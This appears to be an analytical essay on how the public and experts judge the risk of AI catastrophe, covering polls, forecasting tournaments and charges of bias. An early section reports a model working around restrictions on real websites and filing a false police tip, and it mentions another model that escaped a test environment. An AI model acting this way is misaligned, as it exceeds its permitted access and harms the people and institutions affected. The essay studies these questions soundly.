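A panel can show changes more precisely because it questions the same people repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a panel some of the same questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. A third round would show which people had changed their answers since the summer, though it could not prove that the warnings were the cause. Comparing people who had heard the warnings with people who had not would help, as long as the two groups' answers had followed the same trend before September.

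### Did October's incidents make loss of control less abstract?

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, a version of Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

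Loss of control is hard to picture when it means software copying itself between unnamed computers, but people could now think of a particular model, city and website. Because of the availability heuristic, these details should make loss of control seem more likely. If Slovic's reasoning about small accidents applies here, people might also treat the incidents as a signal that AI companies do not fully control their systems.

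But the examples could have the opposite effect. A false tip that wastes a little police time is more like a present harm than like human extinction. Someone might conclude that AI systems sometimes ignore their limits without serious consequences. The incidents may therefore have made loss of control easier to imagine but less frightening. They were also not the first concrete examples, since people in Engagious' August groups had already begun to find catastrophe plausible after hearing how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment.

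None of the polls described above can settle the matter, since they all finished interviewing before Anthropic published its report. A new poll would also be hard to interpret, because people who had heard about the incidents would mostly be those who follow AI news closely, and they might have been more worried to begin with. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

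An experiment could better separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of vividness. Researchers could ask one group to read the story of the police tip and other incidents, a second to read a dry summary of how often such incidents occurred and how serious they were, and a third to read about something unrelated. If both texts about the incidents raised people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe equally, the evidence would probably be responsible. Vividness would be the more likely cause if the story raised them more. Asking participants to name an example of AI escaping control would also show whether the incidents came to mind more easily.

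### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Most of these polls asked people to choose a phrase, such as "moderate" or "somewhat concerned". When people are asked for a numerical probability instead, their answers can depend enormously on how researchers word the question. The strongest evidence for this comes from a public survey in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a report on an expert tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in 2023.

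The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. The median answer was 5% for extinction overall and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers showed members of the same sample ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then estimated the same extinction risks by completing the phrase "1 in X".

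| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 160 million lives. A 1 in 30 million chance is an expected loss of about 270, roughly the number of people who die on US roads in two or three days. Judged by expected loss, the first answer would put AI catastrophe ahead of almost any present harm and the second would put it behind many of them, although nothing about AI had changed between the two answers.

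The smaller number is not necessarily the more considered one, even though participants had seen what small probabilities look like. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that when the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several participants simply chose the lowest odds that remained. They may have been badly wrong about the risk, or they may have been trying to say that it was very small, but in both cases they took their number from the list.

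A percentage scale can similarly push answers upwards. People rarely use percentages below 1, so someone who means "almost impossible" may write 1%, which is far higher than 1 in 30 million. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the most common answer Americans gave for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, though the median was around 15%. Karger also recalls, in paraphrase, an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and then put its probability at about 15%.

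The follow-up both asked for odds and listed example events, so it cannot show which change mattered more. Odds such as "1 in a million" may remind people of lotteries, while a list that includes lightning strikes may pull their answers towards tiny numbers. One reader of the institute's announcement proposed a way to separate these effects. Some participants would see rare events described in percentages, and others would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five. If the examples are responsible, the first group should give much lower estimates than the second.

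POLITICO's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% are shares of people, not probabilities, so the result does not mean they should be hundreds of thousands of times smaller. It affects them less directly, because if many people have no settled estimate of the risk, the answer options will help determine whether they call it likely, moderate or concerning. The 27% in The Argument's poll may include some people who would have written "1 in 30 million" on another form, which would make it less puzzling that so few of the 27% ranked AI as a top issue.

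Answer format affects estimates in percentages more directly. These include the answers that Coleman and colleagues received when they asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. They also include the estimates from the Harvard audience, who chose between broad bands. Kestin and Soares list those bands as one possible reason the audience gave higher estimates than AI researchers, who had typed in their own numbers. Confidence in an estimate does little to prevent this effect. The 395 Americans whose median estimate for extinction within a century was 5% were fairly confident, yet the institute's participants started with the same median and gave a different one when the format changed.

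Comparisons within one answer format seem more reliable. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 40% of the median for extinction from all causes when participants answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. People's sense of how AI compares with other dangers may therefore be fairly stable even when their estimates vary with the format. Similarly, comparing answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question should be more reliable than comparing different polls, since any distortion from its wording should affect the March and September results about equally.

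## Expert forecasts: are specialists subject to the same tendencies?

Experts can still be prone to scope insensitivity, availability, dread and probability neglect, even though they have usually thought about a danger for much longer than poll respondents. For AI, the most detailed record of expert judgement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds from June to October 2022. The same project ran the public survey in which a new answer format drastically lowered estimates of extinction risk.

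### Four months of argument

Eighty of the participants were experts, including 32 on AI and others on biological, nuclear and climate risks. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. They had earned that record on questions about the near future, such as who would win a foreign election. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, describes its four stages:

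1. Participants made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other and could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

Participants wrote more than five million words to explain their forecasts, and those whose teammates found their comments most useful won cash prizes. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The final median forecasts for 2100 were:

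| Event by 2100 | Experts in that field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids or other natural events cause human extinction | 0.004% | About the same |

In a world of eight billion people, a 3% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 240 million lives, and a 0.38% chance is an expected loss of about 30 million. By that measure, even the superforecasters had reason to take AI seriously, and both groups gave it the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent the various threats. This need not be probability neglect, because a loss that large can justify spending money to prevent it even when its probability is below 1%. The superforecasters also responded to differences in probability. They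 thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, and at the end of the tournament they put nuclear risk first when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that had not yet spent anything on prevention.

Debate changed few minds. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction fell from 6% to 3% over the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points shrank by about half, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight on this convergence because news about AI may have affected the answers, and because about half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

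*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views. It suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody could soon prove them wrong about 2100. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. Collecting arguments for one side could also bias people's judgments through the availability heuristic, because those arguments would then come to mind most easily.

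The forecasts alone don't prove this. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses human abilities should give a low risk for 2024 and a high one for 2100. The debate also took place in typed comments spread over dozens of questions, and some participants later complained that their opponents had barely engaged. Participants might have changed their forecasts more if they had discussed one or two central disagreements in person.

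### Who was right about the near future?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

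On AI, however, the experts did better. Both groups underestimated its progress, but the superforecasters gave lower probabilities to all four of these advances:

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
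| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are not independent, because faster progress than expected in language models would make all four more likely. If they were, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the whole set would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. The Olympiad result alone is about 3.7 times as likely on the experts' figures. The true strength of the evidence lies between these two numbers, probably much nearer the lower one.

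The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Experts may tend to expect fast change in their own fields, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, but they are a reason not to treat the AI results as proof of generally better judgement.

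### Why the scores do not settle the odds of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of long-term risk. Karger had expected this because people who disagreed about extinction had given surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years, so scoring those forecasts could do little to show which side was more accurate.

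Predicting whether AI will kill everyone also differs from predicting an AI system's exam score, because the forecaster must judge whether developers can control advanced systems, whether governments will restrict them, and whether a hostile system could defeat human resistance. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to replace human workers cheaply, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the tournament's because only some participants answered.) The experts' estimate was still six times as high under the same assumption, so being wrong about the pace of progress can explain only part of the disagreement.

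Karger and his colleagues later brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of a disaster by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by then. The organisers looked for events before 2030 that might bring the two sides closer, but the best one would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of their disagreement seems to be about when AI will become dangerous, and nobody can determine that from 2025 exam scores.

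Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had anticipated the difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which describes a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Waiting until 2100 would hardly help, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if humanity did not survive, and survival would be almost no evidence for the superforecasters' view over the experts'. The experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, so it would be only 1.03 times as probable on the superforecasters' view.

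### Reasons the experts may have been too high

People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, so specialists may be more worried than average before they weigh the evidence. According to the tournament's report, about 42% of the experts across all fields had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to help others in the ways that do the most good, and many of them regard AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. Forty-four percent of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

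Suppose, for illustration, that experts who had attended such a meeting gave extinction an average probability of 10% and the others gave it 1%. The average for the whole group would be 4.8% if 42% had attended and 1.8% if only 9% had, even though no one had changed their answer. This example doesn't establish the actual gap between attendees and other experts, and attending the meetings could be a result of good judgement. Doctors who go to conferences on antibiotic resistance probably worry about it more than other doctors do, partly because they know more about it.

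Self-selection may also have kept out the most worried experts, who Karger told Rodriguez and Harris may have been too busy to spend months on a tournament. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, meaning they were the people willing to take part and not a random selection from their fields.

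Another possible influence is anchoring, in which an estimate stays close to a number the person has recently seen. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were 5%. The AI experts' first median was 6%, which is consistent with anchoring. But the superforecasters had the same material and gave a median of 0.5%, so anchoring could explain the gap only if it affected experts more. The experts also ended further from 5% than they began. It is not known whether a different answer format would lower experts' estimates as it lowered the public's. Karger said in 2024 that his team had not yet tried the test on experts or superforecasters.

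Daily exposure to stories of catastrophe could raise experts' estimates through availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily. A researcher who spends every week working out how an AI might deceive its makers can easily think of ways for it to happen. The table of forecasts fits this explanation. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for AI and nuclear war but agreed with them about natural events, where the geological record offers some guidance. We would expect people to rely more on what comes to mind when they have no such record. But the same pattern would appear if people already worried about these risks were more likely to study them, or if experts knew more about them than superforecasters.

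Daily exposure does not seem to be the whole explanation, because participants who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others too. Someone who studies rogue AI all week has no obvious reason to think more often about nuclear war. A general belief that civilisation is fragile would explain this pattern better, as would a belief that the dangers are connected, for example because AI could make biological weapons easier to build.

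No researcher has isolated any of these influences, for instance by randomly assigning new specialists to spend a year on either catastrophe scenarios or another topic. The tournament also did not measure how much participants dreaded AI, so it is unclear whether AI experts, like the experts in Slovic's early studies, give dread less weight than the public does.

### Reasons the superforecasters may have been too low

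Superforecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. To forecast whether a president will lose office next year, for example, a forecaster might count how many presidents in comparable countries lost office in a typical year, then adjust for current news. Unlike the availability heuristic, this method relies on counting cases rather than recalling memorable ones. But both can mislead people about an event that has never happened. The residents of flood plains who prepared only for the worst flood they remembered were relying on a kind of base rate that was too low.

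The tournament's scores show why forecasters tend to expect little change and how this habit can fail. Individual superforecasters and experts could not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that changed slowly. A forecaster who always expects little change will score well in most years but badly when a technology suddenly improves. In 2022, some superforecasters suspected that excitement about AI was the same hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. The history made this a reasonable suspicion, but AI reached the Olympiad medal standard within three years.

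Superforecasters also had arguments that do not depend on past frequencies. Several teams thought it would be extremely hard for an AI to kill everyone, since some people live on remote islands and in deserts and forests, where they would pose no threat to the AI. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people remained. This argument is a good reason to think extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but it does not explain why superforecasters also gave a much lower estimate than the experts did for a catastrophe, which would leave up to 90% of people alive.

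The medians don't show how much people within each group disagreed. Individual superforecasters' estimates of extinction from AI differed by many orders of magnitude, and a few people answered exactly zero. A zero could mean that the person rounded a small chance down to nothing, or that they firmly believed extinction from AI is impossible. It is hard to tell which without asking how they would respond to a small but definite probability.

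### What other AI researchers believe

The tournament's 32 AI experts had volunteered to think about threats to humanity. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sought a broader sample by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. He received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Around 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. Because only about 10% of those emailed replied, the survey may overrepresent people with strong views on either side.

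Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps, since Field's map of the beliefs includes links with correlations as low as 0.25.

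Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, because a researcher can think a danger deserves attention but gets too much of it. We can therefore infer little from the 77% figure about how many experts would prioritize catastrophe over present harms.

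Many respondents did not know basic ideas of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the challenge of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. The least concerned respondents tended to know the least about such ideas.

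Field concludes that better communication should begin by explaining these concepts. If availability guides such judgements, someone who has never heard why AI might resist shutdown will probably think loss of control less likely. But the cause could also run the other way, because researchers who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Greater concern among people who know the arguments also doesn't show that the arguments are right, since people who can explain the rules of astrology are more likely than others to believe in it. The most concerned respondents had a gap in their knowledge too, as they knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

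### Salience among 272 specialists

Saeri and colleagues compared a much wider range of AI risks in a three-round survey, known as a Delphi study. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, job loss and weapons. For each risk in their own field, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion, or lasting damage to something like democracy.

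The participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament were much lower, but a catastrophe there required about 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other. The answer format may also have raised the participants' estimates. A participant with no firm view may put a few points on every level, which would help explain why no risk fell below 5% even when the researchers asked people to assume sensible precautions.

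Participants also chose the three risks that most concerned them, this time from the whole list of 24. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5% of participants. The leading answers were:

| Risk | Share naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
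| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Only some of these matched the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's field may attract votes because they are salient, or that participants cared about things the severity scale did not fully capture. The salience explanation is plausible, since an expert on cyberattacks who teaches has probably seen some students trust a chatbot too much.

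However, the two rankings came from different sets of people. Only specialists in a risk rated its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern, so the mismatch cannot show which set was mistaken. Specialists in overreliance, for example, may have underestimated it. A better test of salience would compare how often people inside and outside each field chose that field's risk. If outsiders favoured risks that had recently been in the news and insiders did not, availability would be a likely cause. The researchers have published their data, which may make this comparison possible.

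They also acknowledge that participants may have found severe harm easier to picture for an attack than for a gradual social change. If ease of imagining affects experts as it did the students in Sherman's disease experiment, the ratings would favour sudden catastrophes over diffuse harms. The effect cannot have been overwhelming, because participants rated false information among the five most severe risks. They also still put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment above 10% when they assumed sensible precautions.

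Few of the leading concerns are only present harms or only catastrophic risks. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers both malware that criminals write with AI and biological weapons that could kill millions. Disinformation already misleads voters and might also help a dictator take permanent control. The vote is therefore poor evidence that specialists prioritize either present harms or catastrophe. Recruitment could also have affected the vote, since some participants nominated themselves and only 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited directly completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own subjects.

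### Specialists in present harms

No study appears to have tested specialists in present harms as the 2022 tournament tested people who study catastrophe. The Delphi panel included specialists who rated discrimination, privacy and fraud, but nobody has scored their forecasts or compared them with superforecasters' answers to the same questions. The evidence on expert bias therefore mostly concerns catastrophe experts. For example, critics can quote the share of those experts with ties to effective altruism, but no comparable figure shows how many researchers who study biased algorithms have ties to civil rights groups.

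Specialists could be subject to the same tendencies. People who care about discrimination are more likely to choose a career studying it. An auditor who examines hiring software only after applicants complain will see many faulty programs, and may overestimate how common they are. But she may also know about faults that outsiders miss, in which case her higher estimate would be more accurate than theirs.

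Researchers could tell these possibilities apart much sooner for present harms than for extinction. They could ask fraud specialists and superforecasters how many AI-related complaints the FBI will record in its next annual report, and what share of a random sample of hiring programs will fail an independent test for bias. If specialists guessed too high year after year, exposure to bad cases would be a likely reason. If they consistently forecast more accurately than the superforecasters, their greater worry would more likely reflect knowledge.

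## How each side uses these biases against the other

Writers on both sides of the argument about AI have blamed their opponents' priorities on faulty judgement. Advocates who focus on catastrophe say people ignore the danger because nobody has lived through it. Their critics say these advocates have mistaken a frightening story for a forecast. Some writers name a bias that psychologists have studied, while others only imply one. Even when a charge of bias is true, the accused person's conclusion may be right.

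### Why people might ignore a catastrophe

In 2008 Yudkowsky asked why so few people were working to prevent human extinction. He suggested that people have no extinction to remember, that donors prefer projects that will probably succeed even when little is at stake, and that people look to one another to decide how to react. In an experiment he describes, 75% of people who were alone in a room left to report smoke coming under the door, but only 10% did when they sat with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it.

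He also thinks people stop treating extinction as a matter of real deaths. They would be horrified by a proposal to destroy Paris, he writes, but they discuss the end of humanity "with perfect calm". He offered this as a personal observation because nobody had yet run experiments on it. The surveys by Schubert and colleagues later gave it mixed support. Most participants wanted to prevent extinction, but without prompting, few members of the public thought it uniquely bad.

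In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord partly blames two of the same biases for the neglect of extinction risk. He argues that the availability heuristic works tolerably well for dangers that people can learn to manage by trial and error, but fails for extinction, which nobody can experience first and prevent afterwards. He also argues that scope insensitivity leads people to regard every nuclear war as an utter disaster and miss the difference between one that kills millions and one that kills a thousand times as many. Ord also points to incentives. A country that pays to make extinction less likely shares the benefit with the whole world, and politicians rarely plan far beyond the next election, so governments would have reasons to neglect the danger even if everyone judged it accurately.

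The AI researcher Andrew Critch was more concerned about the people who build AI. In 2018 he drafted a passage for a research agenda he wrote with David Krueger, warning that developers may overestimate their control over a system, grow fond of it through familiarity, or persist with a flawed design because they have already invested so much in it. He removed the passage after a prospective co-author objected that AI researchers would not know enough cognitive science to follow it. Critch accepted that scope insensitivity could make people overestimate or underestimate the danger, but he worried more about underestimates, partly because AI researchers seemed generally optimistic about their work. That reason has weakened now that some researchers at leading companies publicly put the chance of extinction above 10%.

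### Why people might exaggerate it

Among the critics, the psychologist Steven Pinker draws most directly on research about bias. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that people are bad at estimating small probabilities and instead imagine how events might unfold, so a science-fiction plot can worry them as much as a real hazard. He rejects most alarm about AI and wants people to save their worry for threats such as nuclear war and climate change. He is not arguing on behalf of people AI is harming now.

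The security researcher Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, also dismisses the danger, calling Jacob Coxon's warning "absolutely preposterous". He thinks films about murderous robots make extinction seem more likely and that worried people mostly hear from others who share their worry. He comes close to describing the availability heuristic without naming it.

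Other critics rely less on psychology. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks. He objects that nobody has given a convincing account of how a hostile AI would kill every human, and that a decade of warnings has mainly made AI companies richer and more powerful. Both objections could be true even if no advocate had made an error of judgement.

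In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball implies a bias without naming one. He argues that the AI industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, so the public has learned to respond to its warnings with alarm. In his view, the real counter-argument is about how the industry frames the subject, not about the probabilities. But a reader who accepts his argument about framing still has to decide how likely a catastrophe is.

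The title of the political writer Michael Lind's article *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) suggests that fear has outrun the evidence. Much of his case, however, is legal. He regards AI as a tool with different uses in different industries, and thinks that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers. That legal argument does not depend on whether the public is panicking.

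Advocates for addressing present harms tend to complain that existential risk takes attention away from them. *AI and the falling sky* (2024), a paper on medical ethics, argues that this happens because existential risk grabs headlines, and that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about ethics. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, has also called talk of extinction a distraction from problems such as discrimination. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are more conciliatory in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously and object to weaknesses in the analysis, not to anyone's state of mind.

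*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* selects three arguments from the popular media: that extinction risk is a distraction, that the danger comes from flawed human beings, and that people will have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe. None of these arguments requires the people who issue extinction warnings to be biased, so psychology is a smaller part of the case against the warnings than the word "panic" suggests.

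### The four tendencies, with charges and replies

Ord accuses people of scope insensitivity, meaning that they give too little weight to how much worse extinction would be than other disasters. Present-harm advocates can answer that they disagree about how likely extinction is. Marcus could think extinction a billion times worse than a plane crash and still put wrongful arrests first, if he thinks no AI is going to kill everyone. Others may understand how much worse extinction would be but give no weight to people who may never be born.

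These critics could accuse catastrophe-focused advocates of scope insensitivity, though none of them does. Someone focused on extinction may overlook a faulty algorithm that overcharges 100 million customers by $20 each. The advocates could reply that the loss totals $2 billion. US regulators are willing to impose costs of roughly $13 million to prevent one death, so by that standard the loss is about as bad as 150 deaths. Extinction has a larger expected loss unless its probability is below about 1 in 50 million. The strength of this reply depends entirely on that probability, which the two sides dispute.

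Yudkowsky and Ord say that availability bias leads people to dismiss extinction because they cannot remember one. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* offers a possible answer by arguing that forecasts should start from a base rate, which it puts at zero for human extinction. This argument relies on the historical record instead of memory, and the record does tell us something about natural risk. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 0.1% chance of wiping it out in each century, it would have had only a 5% chance of lasting this long, so the natural risk is probably below 0.1% per century. But none of those centuries included highly capable AI, so the record is poor evidence about the risk from AI. The essay concedes that the past is a limited guide.

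Pinker and Hamiel make the opposite charge, that fiction has made catastrophe too easy to imagine. Yudkowsky made a similar criticism himself in 2008, when he complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films "as if they were documentaries". He called this mistake generalisation from fictional evidence. Someone who warns of catastrophe can therefore agree that films mislead the public and still say that her own argument does not depend on them. Hamiel also complains that doom scenarios are "fuzzy", which is hard to reconcile with his point about films. As Sherman's experiment suggested, a scenario that is hard to picture should seem less likely, unless people fill the gaps with scenes from films.

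Davies and Roy-Stang apply the same research in ways that could count against either side. People may come to believe that companies' products are safe just because the companies keep saying so. If algorithmic bias dominates the news for a while, people may treat it as typical of what can go wrong with AI and give it money that would do more good elsewhere. These are predictions, and Davies and Roy-Stang suggest experiments to test whether such biases affect views of AI.

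Lind's word "panic" brings dread to mind. Catastrophe-focused advocates can reply that some qualities that make a danger dreadful, such as being impossible to stop once it has begun, are also good reasons to prevent it. They can also deny that their fear came before their reasoning. Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected AI to bring more benefit than biotechnology or nanotechnology, and that it gave him "not the least anxiety". He says he became worried only after working through the problems in detail. His account may be inaccurate, since people often remember their changes of mind as more reasoned than they were.

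The investment writer Joe Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, thinks people dread AI catastrophe too little. He imagines a new form of nuclear power that would provide cheap energy but have a 10% chance of killing everyone within the next 50 years. He thinks most people would refuse it, yet AI development continues even though Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk from AI higher than that. Wiggins explains the difference by the affect heuristic. The word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, while many people know AI as something that makes daily life a little easier.

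Readers must accept the 10% for Wiggins's imaginary reactor, but they can doubt it for AI, so his comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from feeling and how much from disbelief. He acknowledges that some people find the claims about AI preposterous, and he does not try to judge the estimates. An experiment could separate the two causes by asking people to assume the same odds and benefits for both technologies.

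On probability neglect, Hamiel accuses people who warn of extinction of blowing "incredibly minuscule probabilities" out of proportion. His example is a report by the research organisation RAND that found no scenario in which AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but "could not rule out the possibility". He has a point about the wording, because researchers can rule out very little and a frightened reader may not ask how likely the remaining possibility is. But Hubinger puts the chance above 10%, so anyone who finds that absurd has to dispute his estimate. The charge better fits someone who argues that even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction should outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky named that kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 and has long criticised it.

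Critics may make the opposite error and treat a real chance as zero. Yudkowsky cites a study in which people said which of two causes of death was more common, then gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were right only 90% of the time. He also writes that the physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" to Leo Szilard's proposal that a chain reaction could be used to build nuclear weapons. According to the historian Richard Rhodes, Fermi saw only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, by which he meant about 10%.

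Critics can fairly reply that overconfidence also affects people who are almost certain of doom. They can add that wrongly dismissed ideas are easier to remember than the many that experts were right to dismiss.

| Tendency | Charge against those who discount catastrophe | Reply | Charge against those who fear it | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope insensitivity | They miss how much worse extinction would be | They dispute its probability, or whether future people count | They overlook small harms to millions of people | Extinction has the larger expected loss unless its chance is tiny |
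| Availability | They cannot remember an extinction | History contains none, and they have other reasons for doubt | They have films and stories in mind | Their arguments do not depend on fiction |
| Dread | AI feels too helpful to be dangerous | They doubt the odds | They are panicking | Their fear followed their reasoning |
| Probability neglect | They round a small chance to zero | Near-certainty of doom is overconfident too | They inflate a minuscule chance | They do not think it is minuscule |

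### How common the psychological charge is

A handful of writers cannot show how often people argue this way. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied a much larger collection of arguments, made by guests on 491 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between April 2018 and March 2026. Two AI models, Claude and DeepSeek, separately broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and their supporting premises. GPT-4.1 then compared the two models' answers and produced a final version, which contained 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation.

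The models then grouped the chains about existential risk by the mechanism each relied on. The published catalogue lists 115 chains from pessimists and 101 from optimists. Six pessimists, in one chain each, blame complacency and denial, including the complacency that comes from never having seen a catastrophe. In two chains, optimists attribute fear of AI to a century of fiction about robots, and in a third to prominent men's anxiety about no longer being the cleverest people around. These nine chains make up about 4% of the total.

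Most of the guests' arguments were about AI. The most common pessimistic mechanism, with 14 chains, was a superintelligent system whose goals leave no place for humans. The most common optimistic one, with ten, was the lack of a credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

The true share of psychological claims may be higher. The models summarised each conversation before analysing it, and may have dropped passing remarks about other people's motives. The students checked the extracted chains but not the later grouping. Podcast guests who have hours to explain themselves also probably make more technical arguments than people on social media do. The study classed people by whether they thought AI would cause an existential catastrophe, not by what they wanted governments to do first, so not all the optimists were present-harm advocates. Still, the result is good evidence that people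 who discuss the subject at length mostly don't accuse anyone of bias.

### Three questions to ask about a charge of bias

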